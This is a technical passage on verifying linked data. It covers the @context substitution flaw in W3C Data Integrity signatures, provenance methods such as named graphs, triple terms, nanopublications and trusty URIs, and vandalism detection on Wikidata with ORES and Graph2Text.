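A signature may not cover every field in a record. Suppose the archive adds `"lyricist": "Tsvetan Radoslavov"` to the record, but its context doesn't define `lyricist`. JSON-LD programs traditionally drop undefined fields without reporting an error when they convert a record to RDF. The signature then doesn't cover the lyricist, and anyone could change the name without making the check fail. The draft requires programs to report an error whenever the conversion drops data.

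### A swapped name and a valid signature

*Multiple significant security vulnerabilities in the design of data integrity* (tplooker, 2024) describes a more serious problem with contexts, which is that someone can change the apparent meaning of a signed record without invalidating the signature. MATTR, a company that makes credential software, reported the problem privately to the specification's editors on 8 May 2024. It became public on 21 June in issue 272 of the specification's GitHub repository.

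The attack works because the signature covers the RDF statements but not the JSON text or the context that produced them. tplooker, in *Data Integrity @context substitution vulnerability example script*, demonstrates it on a record for a man named John Peter Doe. The attacker swaps the values of two fields, then substitutes a context that swaps their meanings back:

| | Record as signed | Record as altered |
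|---|---|---|
| Value of `firstName` | "John" | "Peter" |
| Value of `middleName` | "Peter" | "John" |
| `firstName` stands for | the IRI for first names | the IRI for middle names |
| `middleName` stands for | the IRI for middle names | the IRI for first names |
| RDF statements | first name "John", middle name "Peter" | first name "John", middle name "Peter" |

The RDF statements are the same, so the canonical text, the hash and the signature are too. But a program that checks the signature and then reads the `firstName` field directly will get "Peter" as the man's first name.

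The script also swaps two fields that matter more, `isEmployed` and `isOver18`. In the signed record, `isEmployed` is true and `isOver18` is false. After the swap, `isOver18` is true, so a 17-year-old with a job could pass as an adult.

The attack doesn't work on a program that loads the record into a graph database, because the program stores the statements and discards the field names. Michael Jones, a member of the working group, similarly said in the discussion that there might be no problem if programs used only the derived RDF, but that in practice they read the JSON. The attack is therefore a greater threat to websites and apps that treat signed linked data as ordinary JSON than to reasoners.

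### Sign the bytes or check the context?

Critics wanted signatures to cover the file's exact bytes, or at least the context. In their view, a consumer should need to trust only a public key before checking a signature, and should reject an altered file before interpreting any of it. One participant, tplooker, argued that Data Integrity also makes the consumer trust every context an issuer might use. Another, OR13, pointed out that ordinary signatures already work on JSON-LD files and asked W3C not to publish the specification as a Recommendation.

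The editors replied that a field name means nothing without its context: "Two documents with different @context values are different documents." A program that encounters an unknown context should reject the record or translate it into a known context. MATTR's script instead adds the malicious context to the verifier's own list of trusted contexts. When the editors removed the line that does this, the check failed.

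They also argued that signing the context wouldn't prevent misreadings. An issuer might honestly define `firstName` as the name that people say first, which in Japan is usually the surname. A consumer who ignores the context will get the name wrong even if nobody has altered a byte.

Signing the exact text would also rule out some legitimate changes. A driver might want to show a foreign car-hire firm only the internationally recognised fields of a licence and leave out those the national authority added. With some of W3C's signature methods, the driver's software can remove both the added fields and the national context without asking the authority to issue a new licence.

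Neither kind of signature catches everything. Suppose a consumer's program accepts whatever context it finds at the address in the record:

| What happens after signing | Signature on the bytes | Signature on the RDF statements |
|---|---|---|
| A program converts the file to another format | Fails, though the data is the same | Passes |
| An attacker swaps two fields and substitutes a context | Fails | Passes, though the fields mislead |
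| A new owner of the context's address changes what a field means | Passes, though the meaning has changed | Fails |

The last row describes the lapsed-domain problem discussed earlier. If a stranger redefines `anthem` in the archive's context, converting the unchanged file produces different statements, so checking them against a signature on the original statements reveals the change. The signature can't reveal that a stranger has redefined a class in an ontology, because the signed statements refer to the class without including its definition.

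Checking against a list of approved contexts solves most of these problems, but the critics had practical objections. One participant, awoie, imagined two regions whose driving licences share a basic vocabulary but also have some local fields. If every verifier must know every region's context, the regions have to keep sending one another updates. The editors' alternative is for the verifier to translate an unfamiliar licence into the shared vocabulary and ignore the local fields.

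tplooker also worried about a verifier that keeps one list for all issuers. An attacker could replace a record's context with another from the list that gives the same field names different meanings. Longley replied that the signature would fail. That is right if the two contexts use different IRIs, but MATTR's script shows a signature passing when both use the same IRIs with the names swapped. Two honest contexts would rarely conflict in that way. A consumer can rule it out by keeping a separate list for each type of record.

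### What W3C decided

The working group left the context outside the signature, so W3C's draft requires an application to check the context after testing the signature. The record's contexts must exactly match the ones the application knows, no other context may appear deeper in the record, and the contents of each context must match a known copy or hash. If any condition fails, the application must reject the record or translate it.

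Translation defeats the attack on John Doe's record. The program first converts the altered record to full IRIs, which gives the first name "John". It then applies its own context, which puts "John" back in the `firstName` field.

The draft allows equivalent methods, such as loading contexts only from approved local copies. It also says applications in everyday use should keep permanent copies of their contexts, although a digital wallet that accepts credentials from any issuer may still have to fetch new ones.

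The group also removed a default rule from the core context for credentials. The rule had given a meaning to any field that no context defined, which made those fields easy to redefine. At a meeting on 26 September 2024, the group also agreed that an issuer may list the hashes of files a credential relies on, including contexts, and that a verifier that uses a listed file must check its hash. Sixteen members voted in favour and Jones abstained. Jones had wanted verifiers to check every listed context, whether or not they used it. Others objected that an attacker could list so many large files that checking them would overwhelm a verifier.

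In April 2026, the group published a first draft of W3C's *Verifiable Credential Data Integrity 1.1*. W3C's *Five First Public Working Drafts published by the Verifiable Credentials Working Group* describes it as a new minor version "without any significant change", so the group does not appear to have reopened the decision.

The compromise is reasonable for linked data, where people constantly convert and combine records. But it relies on developers to do a second check after the signature has passed. The editors thought a demonstration by MATTR, which specialises in credentials, got this wrong, and developers with less experience will probably make the same mistake. The editors seem to have expected this, since they proposed adding malicious contexts to the tests for verification software.

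### Stolen keys and missing signatures

A valid signature doesn't rule out a dishonest publisher, as with the sneaked references, or a thief who has the private key. The owner of a stolen key can publish a notice revoking it. Consumers then know not to trust new signatures, but can't easily tell which old ones are genuine, because a thief can put any date in the `created` field. Rejecting everything the key ever signed would be safe, but might invalidate thousands of good records.

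An attacker who obtains an issuer's private key can forge credentials with valid signatures, and the main worry is that future quantum computers could work out private keys from public ones. W3C published a draft in June 2026 that addresses this problem. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu et al., 2026) describes how an issuer publishes a numbered list of short fingerprints of the credentials it has issued. A forged credential may have a valid signature and a plausible date, but its fingerprint won't match the list. According to CADE's *W3C publishes first draft of Verifiable Credential Forgery Defense specification*, issuers could protect existing credentials this way without reissuing each one. The list itself needs protection that the attacker can't break, and the draft is still at an early stage.

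A publisher can also sign the same data with several unrelated methods. If researchers break one method, consumers can rely on the others.

Several people or organisations can sign one record, but someone who passes it on may be able to remove a signature. W3C's draft gives the example of a company document signed by an engineering chief, a finance chief and a chief executive. If each signs independently, anyone can delete the engineering chief's signature and the other two will still pass verification, which makes it look as if the other two went ahead without the engineer's approval. To prevent this, each person can sign the document together with the previous signatures, so that deleting an earlier one makes the later ones fail. Someone can still remove the last signature, because no later one depends on it, so a consumer has to know how many signatures to expect.

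### Missing statements

If the archive signs its songbook as a whole, nobody can remove a statement without making the signature fail. If it signs each record separately, anyone who redistributes the songbook can leave out the record for Bulgaria, and the remaining signatures will still pass. Under the open-world assumption, the gap looks like ordinary incompleteness. The archive could publish a signed list of its records, but a consumer would have to know that the list exists.

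If one signature covers a dataset of a billion statements, a consumer who looks up a single statement, such as one naming an anthem, can't check the signature without getting the other 999,999,999.

Some of W3C's signature methods allow partial checks by letting the holder of a credential show some statements and hide the rest. One of them includes a separate signature for each statement that the holder may hide. This suits a driving licence, but a billion statements would need 64 gigabytes of signatures, at 64 bytes each. These methods also make it easier, by design, to leave statements out, though an issuer can mark certain statements as compulsory.

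A *Merkle tree* lets a consumer check part of a dataset with a single signature. The publisher hashes every statement, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, then signs that hash. For a billion statements, the tree has about 30 levels. To prove that a statement belongs to the dataset, a server sends it with one neighbouring hash from each level, which adds just under a kilobyte. The consumer hashes the statement, combines the result with the neighbouring hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the signed one.

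The tree can also expose some omissions if the statements are sorted, as they are after canonicalization. All statements that give Bulgaria an anthem are then next to one another. A server can send them with the statements immediately before and after them, and prove that all of these occupy consecutive places in the tree. If the server left out a second anthem, there would be a gap in the sequence. This works for a simple lookup, but not for a query such as "songs by composers born before 1870", whose results are scattered across the dataset.

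Blank nodes make such a tree awkward to maintain. RDFC-1.0 numbers them across the whole dataset, so adding one statement can change the labels of many blank nodes and therefore a large part of the tree. A publisher who wants to offer partial checks would do better to use IRIs throughout. They would also have to design the tree themselves, because RDFC-1.0 defines only the canonical text and Data Integrity doesn't define a tree for large datasets.

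### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature stays valid after the publisher corrects the data. Suppose that in January the archive signs a songbook that gives the wrong composer for an anthem, and in March it signs a corrected version. A website that offers copies can keep supplying the January version, by neglect or on purpose, and its signature will pass every time. Signatures also wouldn't have revealed that Wikidata's servers were giving day-old answers during the outage in May 2026.

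A Data Integrity proof can include an expiry date, after which consumers should reject it. If the archive's signatures last a week, nobody can pass off the January songbook as current in March. But the archive then has to sign its data again every week even if nothing has changed, and a consumer with a good reason to use an old version will find that its signature has expired. A credential can also have dates separate from the signature's, and W3C's draft warns that a verifier who checks only one pair may accept data it should reject.

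The other feature is a *challenge*. The consumer sends a random value, and the signer includes it in a new signature, which shows that the signature wasn't reused from an earlier exchange. This works for logging in to a website, but it would be impractical for a dataset with thousands of users, because the archive would have to keep its private key online and make a new signature for each of them.

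A publisher could keep a signed log of versions, with each entry containing a version number, the hash of that version and the hash of the previous entry. A consumer who has seen version 12 will then refuse version 11, and nobody can rewrite an earlier entry undetected, because the later hashes would no longer match. A dishonest publisher could still show different logs to different people, who would find out only by comparing them. A new consumer also can't tell whether version 11 is the latest, and has to get the current version number from another source.

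## How is the origin of a single statement recorded and checked?

A signature on a whole dataset identifies the publisher, but the publisher may have gathered the statements from thousands of people. A consumer who finds "Despacito" listed as Bulgaria's anthem needs to know who supplied that statement and what they based it on. An RDF statement has no place for this information, so publishers have to attach it in some other way, and consumers have to keep it attached when they copy the data.

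### How merging loses the source

Suppose the archive in Sofia and a prankster each publish one statement about Bulgaria's anthem, on different sites:

```
wd:Q219   wdt:P85   ex:MilaRodino .
wd:Q219   wdt:P85   ex:Despacito .
```

A program that merges the two graphs puts both statements into one set, and nothing in it shows which one came from the archive.

Merging also hides how many publishers made the same statement. If five libraries also publish the archive's statement, the merged graph still contains it only once, so a consumer can no longer tell that "Mila Rodino" had six publishers and "Despacito" had one.

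### Three ways to attach a source

The oldest method is *reification*, which describes a statement in further statements so that there is something to attach a source to:

```
_:s   rdf:type        rdf:Statement .
_:s   rdf:subject     wd:Q219 .
_:s   rdf:predicate   wdt:P85 .
_:s   rdf:object      ex:MilaRodino .
_:s   ex:source       ex:SofiaArchive .
```

These five lines describe the statement that "Mila Rodino" is the anthem without asserting it, so the archive also has to publish the original statement as a sixth line. RDF doesn't tie the description to the original, and if the archive later deletes the original, the description may remain. Most publishers found this method too bulky, although the protein database UniProt uses it.

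The archive can instead put the statement in a named graph and give the source of the graph:

```
ex:g1 { wd:Q219   wdt:P85   ex:MilaRodino . }
ex:g1   ex:source   ex:SofiaArchive .
```

Naming a graph after its source is much shorter, especially if many statements share a source. But a graph's name can stand for anything. One publisher may name graphs after the addresses they came from, another after topics or dates. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) points out that RDF has no standard way to indicate that the names stand for sources, so readers have to learn the convention elsewhere.

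RDF 1.2 adds *triple terms*, which let one statement appear inside another:

```
wd:Q219   wdt:P85       ex:MilaRodino .
_:r       rdf:reifies   <<( wd:Q219 wdt:P85 ex:MilaRodino )>> .
_:r       ex:source     ex:SofiaArchive .
```

The part in double angle brackets is the triple term. The blank node `_:r` is a *reifier*, which stands for something connected with the statement, here the archive's claim that the statement is true. If a library makes the same claim, that claim gets its own reifier, and both records survive when somebody merges the data.

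The first line asserts what the anthem is. Without it, the other two lines record only that the archive made the claim. A patroller could leave out the first line to keep a list of vandalised values and the accounts that entered them, without asserting that any of the values are correct.

Older software can't read triple terms. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Interoperability* (2026) gives a conversion that replaces each triple term with a blank node and four ordinary statements, much like the old reification. The table counts the statements needed in each case, including the original ones. It assumes that a single reifier covers all 1,000 statements from one source, which RDF 1.2 allows.

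| Method | One statement | 1,000 statements from one source |
|---|---|---|
| Reification | 6 | 6,000 |
| Named graph | 2 | 1,001 |
| Triple term | 3 | 2,001 |
| Triple term, converted for older software | 7 | 6,001 |

A reifier that covers many statements is similar to a named graph. This resemblance also came up in a W3C working-group meeting (*RDF & SPARQL WG at TPAC 2025 day 1*, 2025). Named graphs are still the better choice for a large batch of statements from one source, while triple terms are more useful when neighbouring statements have different sources.

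RDF 1.2 isn't finished. Its central specification, W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), became a Candidate Recommendation in April 2026, a late stage at which W3C asks developers to try a design. The file formats were still working drafts that summer. The working group reached consensus on the design only in 2025, according to the Knowledge Graph Conference talk *RDF 1.2 Status Report* (2026), and has until the end of April 2027 under W3C's *RDF & SPARQL Working Group Charter* (2025). W3C's canonicalization standard doesn't yet cover triple terms, so for now a publisher who wants to sign source records should use named graphs or the converted form.

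### Wikidata's references

Wikidata didn't wait for RDF 1.2. It gives every statement an identifier of its own and attaches references to that. In Wikidata's RDF, a reference for the anthem would look roughly like this:

```
wd:Q219      wdt:P85               ex:MilaRodino .
wd:Q219      p:P85                 wds:Q219-1 .
wds:Q219-1   ps:P85                ex:MilaRodino .
wds:Q219-1   prov:wasDerivedFrom   wdref:a7 .
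wdref:a7     pr:P248               ex:StateGazette .
```

The first line is a shortcut for programs that need only the value. The other lines link Bulgaria to the statement, the statement to its reference, and the reference to the publication where the editor found the fact (P248 is Wikidata's "stated in" property).

Wikimedia's software writes the revision history, which shows who made each edit. The reference shows where the editor says the value came from. Because editors write references themselves, a vandal can add one to a false value.

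### Entities, activities and agents

The property `prov:wasDerivedFrom` comes from PROV, a W3C vocabulary from 2013 for describing how things came about. PROV distinguishes *entities*, such as a dataset or a scanned page, *activities*, which use and produce entities, and *agents*, the people, organisations or programs responsible. The archive could describe its songbook like this:

```
ex:songbook        prov:wasGeneratedBy      ex:transcription .
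ex:transcription   prov:used                ex:scan12 .
ex:transcription   prov:wasAssociatedWith   ex:Maria .
ex:Maria           prov:actedOnBehalfOf     ex:SofiaArchive .
```

Here the songbook and the scan are entities, the transcription is an activity, and Maria and the archive are agents. If the archive later finds that scan 12 shows a parody edition, a program can follow these links backwards and list everything transcribed from it.

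A PROV record can describe a single statement only if the statement is in a named graph or has a reifier or an identifier like Wikidata's. PROV records are also ordinary RDF, which anyone can write about anything, so a stranger could publish the same four lines about a songbook that Maria has never seen.

### Who asserts a graph

Publishing a statement isn't the same as vouching for it. A news agency stands behind its own reports, whereas a website that redistributes them may have no opinion about whether they are true. Carroll, Bizer and colleagues (2005), in *Named Graphs, Provenance and Trust*, proposed that publishers record the difference in the data. Their vocabulary has one property for asserting a graph and another for merely quoting it. A publisher can also sign the graph:

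```
ex:g1 {
    wd:Q219   wdt:P85          ex:MilaRodino .
    ex:g1     swp:assertedBy   ex:g1 .
    ex:g1     swp:authority    ex:SofiaArchive .
    ex:g1     swp:signature    "..." .
}
```

The full version also names the signing method and includes a certificate for the key. The second line says that the graph is asserted by itself. If the archive really did authorise the graph, publishing that line is the act of asserting it. Carroll and colleagues compare the line to the promise to pay printed on a Bank of England note. The software leaves out the signature line when it computes the signature, since a signature can't cover itself.

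A redistributor can also sign, by publishing a second graph that quotes the archive's graph, includes that graph's hash and carries the redistributor's own signature. This shows which version the redistributor passed on, without committing it to the archive's claim about the anthem.

Consumers then decide for themselves which graphs to accept. Carroll and colleagues deliberately left this choice out of RDF's logic, because a hobbyist can tolerate errors that a bank can't. They give several examples of trust policies:

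- Prefer a manufacturer's description of a product to a shop's.
- Distrust everything a shop publishes about its competitors.
- Believe information that at least five independent sources have stated.
- Distrust prices more than 50% below the average.

All but the last of these policies depend on knowing who published what, so a consumer can't apply them to a merged graph that doesn't record its sources. The policy about five sources also requires knowing whether the sources are independent, which a list of publishers doesn't show.

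Other researchers had suggested that users rate publishers on each subject. Carroll and colleagues thought keeping such ratings up to date would take an unrealistic amount of work in many fields. Their own policies need less upkeep, but somebody still has to write them, and a policy that suits one application may be wrong for another.

### False attribution

The simplest policy they describe accepts any graph that comes with a statement that somebody asserts it. The program starts with an empty collection, tries adding each graph in turn, and keeps it if the collection then contains such a statement about it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this program would believe fraudulent claims. An attacker could publish:

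```
ex:g2 {
    wd:Q219   wdt:P85          ex:Despacito .
    ex:g2     swp:assertedBy   ex:g2 .
    ex:g2     swp:authority    ex:SofiaArchive .
}
```

The archive had nothing to do with this graph. Restricting the policy to trusted publishers makes matters worse if the program doesn't check signatures. Without any policy, "Despacito" would be one of two anthems from unknown sources, but a program whose policy is to believe the archive accepts it because it trusts the archive. An attacker could also damage the archive's reputation by attributing so much nonsense to it that consumers stop using its data.

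To remedy this, the consumer should accept a graph as the archive's only if it carries a valid signature made with a key known to be the archive's. The consumer should reject a graph whose signature fails and treat an unsigned one as anonymous, whatever name is on it. This loses the benefit of honest records from publishers who don't sign them, and few publishers of linked data sign theirs.

A signature identifies who named a source, but it doesn't show that the source supports the statement. Suppose Maria signs a graph that gives "Despacito" as Bulgaria's national anthem and cites the country's State Gazette. The signature correctly shows that Maria wrote the record, but the Gazette never printed this. The sneaked references at Crossref were a similar case. To check the statement, a person has to read the source, or a program has to compare the two.

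### Nanopublications

Scientists have applied these ideas to individual research results. A *nanopublication* is a very small publication in RDF, usually containing a single claim, with separate named graphs for the claim, its provenance and the details of its publication:

```
ex:assertion    { wd:Q219        wdt:P85               ex:MilaRodino . }
ex:provenance   { ex:assertion   prov:wasDerivedFrom   ex:anthemLaw . }
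ex:pubinfo      { ex:np1         dct:creator           ex:Maria . }
```

A short fourth graph links the other three. The provenance graph shows what the claim is based on, and the publication graph shows who wrote the nanopublication. Someone who takes a result from another team's article would name the article in the provenance graph and themselves in the publication graph.

Nanopublications can cite one another, and an author isn't supposed to change one after publishing it. The original design didn't enforce this, so an author could alter a result and keep its IRI. Existing citations would then point to the altered result.

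### Identifiers that contain a hash

*Making Digital Artifacts on the Web Verifiable and Reliable* (Kuhn and Dumontier, 2015) solves this by putting a hash of the content into the identifier. The result is called a *trusty URI* (a URI is an older and slightly narrower form of IRI). In the example `ex:r1.RA5AbXdpz5DcaYXCh9l3eI9ruBosiL5XDU3rxBbBaUO70`, the letters "RA" identify the method, and the 43 characters after them encode the hash. Each character encodes 6 bits, which gives 258 bits, enough for a 256-bit SHA-256 hash and two zero bits.

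A nanopublication usually contains its own identifier, because its publication graph has to refer to it. This looks circular, since the hash depends on the content and the content includes the hash. The software avoids the problem by leaving a gap:

1. It writes the identifier with a placeholder where the hash will go.
2. It replaces each blank node with an IRI made from that identifier and a number.
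3. It sorts the statements, treats every placeholder as a blank space and computes the hash.
4. It puts the hash in place of every placeholder.

To check a copy, a program turns the hash back into blank spaces wherever it occurs, computes the hash again and compares the two.

Replacing the blank nodes also avoids the hardest part of canonicalization, but it changes the data, so only the publisher can conveniently do it. Anyone else who wants to hash a dataset with blank nodes still needs an algorithm like RDFC-1.0.

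A reader who has a trusty URI can get the content from any server, even an untrustworthy one, and check that it is the content the URI identifies. If the content cites other items by trusty URI, the reader can check those too, then the items they cite, and so on. The publisher gives up some control, because once others have the URI, nobody, including the publisher, can make it refer to different content.

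The protection starts only when somebody else has the identifier. An author can replace a nanopublication that nobody has cited and pretend that the new version was the only one. A trusty URI doesn't show who wrote the content either, since anyone can compute a hash. An attacker could wrap the false anthem in a nanopublication, name the archive as its creator and give it a valid trusty URI.

### One change and the links to it

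Suppose nanopublication C gives the year in which Bulgaria adopted its anthem, B cites C, and A cites B. All three have trusty URIs.

If somebody alters the year in C and leaves C at the same address, its content no longer matches the hash in the identifier. Anyone who follows the link from B, or who starts from A and checks each step, will notice.

If C's author corrects a mistake, the corrected version has a different hash and therefore a different identifier. B still links to the old version, which passes the check as long as somebody keeps a copy. To cite the correction, B's author has to change the link. That changes B's content, so B gets a new identifier too, and A's link to B is now out of date.

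The work grows with each step. If ten items cite C and ten others cite each of those, updating everything takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 new versions, probably by many different authors. Some of them will no longer maintain their items, which will go on citing the mistake. C's author can't add a warning to the old version, because that would change its hash. A careful reader therefore has to look elsewhere for a newer version, even when every check has passed.

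Two items also can't cite each other by trusty URI, because each link would have to contain the other item's hash, so each hash would have to be computed before the other. For example, Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria names Sofia as the capital, and the entry for Sofia names Bulgaria as the country. Wikidata would need to keep ordinary IRIs for Bulgaria and Sofia and use trusty URIs only for fixed versions of the data, such as a weekly dump. Entries within a dump can link to each other because the whole dump is one item with one hash.

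### Tests on large collections

Kuhn and Dumontier tested their software on 156,026 nanopublications, each saved in three file formats. Every nanopublication got the same trusty URI in all three. They then changed one random letter or digit in a copy of each file. For two of the formats, every altered file failed the check. In the third, an XML format called TriX, 1,290 altered files (0.83%) passed with the Java version of the software and 181 (0.12%) with the Python version. All of these changes were in the first two lines, which describe the file format, and didn't affect the data.

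The agreement between formats is the more informative result, since any implementation of SHA-256 should catch a changed letter. Speed wasn't a problem, as the Java software checked about a thousand nanopublications a second in batches.

They also tried 858 files from Bio2RDF, a collection of life-science data, after leaving out 16 that the software couldn't load. A 2-gigabyte file took about five minutes to convert and two to check. The largest, at 177 gigabytes, took 29 hours to convert and about three hours to check on a server with 24 gigabytes of memory. Faster checking helps because the publisher converts a file only once, while each consumer has to check it.

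By 2015, a network of four servers in four countries held 5 million nanopublications with trusty URIs, and each server could supply copies if another shut down. The method hasn't changed much since, and the Trusty URIs website still lists the February 2015 specification as current.

### Signed URIs and a score for each document

A trusty URI does not show who wrote the content. In *Quantifiable integrity for Linked Data on the web*, Braun and Käfer (2023) put a digital signature in the identifier instead of a hash. The resulting *signed URI* depends on both the content and the author's key, so two people who sign the same data get different identifiers.

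Every link to a signed URI makes it easier to detect changes to the linked document. If a library's document links to the archive's songbook, the link contains the songbook's signature, so any change the archive makes to the songbook can be detected by checking it against the link. The more documents link to the songbook, the harder it is to alter or remove it unnoticed. Braun and Käfer wanted to measure this effect and give people a reason to create such links.

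They tested several measures and found that a *trust score* based on hubs and authorities worked well. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised this method for ranking web pages. Each document has two scores, which a program calculates repeatedly:

authority score = sum of the hub scores of the documents that link to it

hub score = sum of the authority scores of the documents it links to

Suppose documents A and B both link to C, and B also links to D. If every score starts at 1, C gets an authority score of 2 and D gets 1. A's hub score is then 2, which is C's authority score, and B's is 3, the sum of C's and D's. In the next round, C's authority score rises to 5 and D's to 3. In practice, a program scales the scores down after each round so that they don't grow forever. An author who wants a high score has a reason to link to well-connected documents, and each of those links helps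 protect someone else's data.

Authors can't compare every possible link, so Braun and Käfer tested rules of thumb for choosing one. Their Additional Reach Strategy worked best. They then simulated a social network in which people published and linked documents, and deleted some of the documents or took them offline. The remaining authors made new links, and the network recovered.

The network recovered its ability to reveal changes. A link contains a document's signature but not its text, so the links can prove that a deleted songbook existed but can't restore it. The simulation also assumes that authors try to raise their scores, and it isn't clear that many real publishers would care. Spammers might care a great deal, and a group of them could presumably raise their scores by linking to one another.

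Braun and Käfer considered storing hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, but rejected this as expensive and inefficient. With their own method, as with trusty URIs, a change to one document requires an update to every document that links to it. The method also puts honest authors at a disadvantage, because a corrected document has a new identifier that nobody has linked to yet, so it starts without the support that the faulty version had built up. An author who cared about the score might put off making corrections.

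For these reasons, identifiers with hashes or signatures suit finished data, such as a research result or a numbered release, but would not work for live data like Wikidata's.

### How many statements have a source, and how good is it?

Beghaeiraveri, Gray and McNeill report that more than 73% of Wikidata statements have a reference. They developed a scoring system for these references, called *RQSS*, and used it to score several samples from 0 to 1 on a range of measures. The average was 0.58, with relatively weak results for completeness and verifiability. Because the average combines such different measures, it is hard to say what 0.58 means for any one statement.

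In an older study, *Provenance Information in a Collaborative Knowledge Graph*, Piscopo, Kaffee and colleagues (2017) had crowd workers judge a sample of references to outside sources, and found that 61% were both relevant to the statement and authoritative. The bad references were often links that had stopped working or now led to a different page. Multiplying the two percentages would not give a reliable share of well-sourced statements, because the studies are years apart and the 61% covers only references to outside sources. Other references name only the Wikipedia edition from which a program imported the value, so finding the same value in Wikipedia does very little to confirm it.

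### What gets lost in copying

Even good references help only if they reach the consumer, and many common ways of copying Wikidata leave them out. A query that uses the `wdt:` shortcut returns the anthem without its reference. The smaller "truthy" dump, an obvious choice for anyone who just wants the facts, contains the shortcuts but no references.

The benchmark graphs used to train embedding models, such as FB15k-237, list subjects, relations and values, with no column for a source. Programs that convert statements to text for a language model usually omit the source too, producing something like "Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito". A search index that stores one value for each property also has no place for it. Nothing in these formats distinguishes a value backed by a law from one that an anonymous editor has just added.

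A consumer could avoid this loss by storing with each statement an 8-byte number that points to a separate table of sources. For a billion statements, the numbers would take up 8 gigabytes, plus the table. If a source turned out to be unreliable, the consumer could find all statements from it and delete them, or retrain a model without them. A program can also show the sources to its users. Carroll and colleagues describe an early browser that gathered data from many sites and displayed facts from different authors in different styles, so that readers could decide how far to trust each one.

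## Can false statements be detected from their content?

A good record of origin shows who entered "Despacito" as Bulgaria's anthem and what source they cited, but not whether the statement is true. To judge that, a program has to look at the statement itself. It can test the statement against rules, score the edit that added it, read the cited page, or check whether other sources agree. All of these checks work better on absurd values than on plausible ones.

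### A rule for anthems

Publishers and consumers can write rules for RDF data in SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a W3C standard. A rule for anthems could look like this:

```
ex:AnthemRule
    rdf:type              sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetSubjectsOf   wdt:P85 ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path    wdt:P85 ;
        sh:class   ex:NationalAnthem
    ] .
```

The rule applies to everything that has an anthem and requires each anthem to belong to the class of national anthems. If the data lists "Despacito" as an anthem but classifies it only as a pop song, a SHACL program reports an error. A reasoner with a similar definition would instead infer that "Despacito" is a national anthem.

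Suppose a vandal enters "Shumi Maritsa", Bulgaria's anthem until the 1940s, as the country's current anthem. It passes because it belongs to the right class, national anthems. A stricter rule could require the anthem's country to be Bulgaria, which would catch Norway's anthem but not this one. Another could reject anthems with an end date, but only if somebody has entered the date. A vandal can also enter "Despacito" as Bulgaria's anthem and add a statement that it is a national anthem, and then both false statements pass.

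Wikidata has its own rules, called property constraints. An editor who enters a value that breaks one gets a warning but can usually still save the value. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites work that expresses these constraints in SHACL and SPARQL, which would let consumers run them on their own copies of the data.

Rules take a lot of work to write by hand, as Shami, Marchesin and Silvello point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (2026), and programs that learn rules from data do best on common kinds of fact. One dataset in their benchmark contains about 1,300 false statements that its makers produced by altering true ones. The makers kept every subject and value in the right class, so a rule like the one above would miss all of these false statements.

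### How Graph2Text scores an edit

Vandalism often has other signs, such as an insult in a label or an account created five minutes earlier. A classifier can learn these signs from past edits. Wikimedia developed one called ORES in 2016 to help Wikidata's patrollers. Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli (2017), in *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata*, reported that their classifier could catch 89% of vandalism while cutting patrollers' work by 98%. It relied much more on who the editor was than on the edit itself.

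Trokhymovych and colleagues designed a replacement, Graph2Text, that pays more attention to what the editor changed. It works in four steps:

1. It compares the new version of an entry with the previous one and lists everything the editor inserted, removed or changed.
2. It turns each change into text by replacing Wikidata's identifiers with English labels, and puts the type of change in front. The vandalised anthem would become something like "insert: Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito".
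3. A language model trained on about 100 languages scores each piece of text, and the program averages the scores.
4. A second model combines the average with information about the edit and the editor, such as the account's age, and estimates the probability that somebody will revert the edit.

The data consists of 4.84 million edits that people made between September 2021 and September 2023. The researchers counted an edit as vandalism if somebody had reverted it, so nobody labelled the edits by hand. They left out edit wars and cases where editors reverted themselves, which removed about 58% of the reverted edits. They kept the last three months of data for testing.

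Graph2Text had an *AUC* of 0.924 on the test data, which means that a randomly chosen reverted edit has a 92.4% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen edit that wasn't reverted. Guessing would give 50%. *Wikidata Vandalism Detection* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2017) reached 0.920 in the contest described in *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017), where programs had to score edits in near real time. AUCs from different test sets aren't comparable, so these two results don't show how much the field has advanced since the contest.

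A more practical measure is what share of edits patrollers have to review if they start with the highest scores. With Graph2Text, they would find 70% of the vandalism in the top 4% of edits and 90% in the top 9%. To find 99%, they would have to review 29% of edits, compared with 55% using ORES. If checking every edit would require 100 patrollers on duty at all times, as estimated earlier, finding 99% of the vandalism would require 29 with Graph2Text and 55 with ORES.

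Reverts are an imperfect guide to vandalism, so the researchers also had an experienced editor label 1,000 edits, chosen to cover the full range of scores. Graph2Text had an AUC of 0.932 on this sample, and ORES had an AUC of about 0.89. But the researchers left out 245 edits that the editor was unsure about, which makes the test easier than real patrolling, because edits that an expert can't judge are probably the hardest for a program too.

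### Anonymous and new editors

Graph2Text flagged edits by anonymous users 4.43 times as often as edits by registered users, and for ORES the ratio was 5.69. Anonymous editors vandalise more, so a fair classifier wouldn't necessarily have a ratio of 1. A version of Graph2Text that ignored all information about the editor had a ratio of 2.07 but found less vandalism. The researchers chose the more accurate version.

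False alarms can drive newcomers away, because people whose first edits get reverted often stop contributing. This leaves fewer volunteers to look for vandalism. Relying on information about the editor also helps a patient attacker, who can make harmless edits for a year before entering a false value.

### Where Graph2Text is in use

Wikimedia launched Graph2Text in November 2025, according to *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal* on Phabricator, its developers' task tracker. Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells data to large companies, had asked for it. An early installation had an AUC of only 0.899 on the expert's sample, partly because the program left out the entry's name when it turned edits into text. The developers fixed this before the launch, which brought the AUC back to 0.934.

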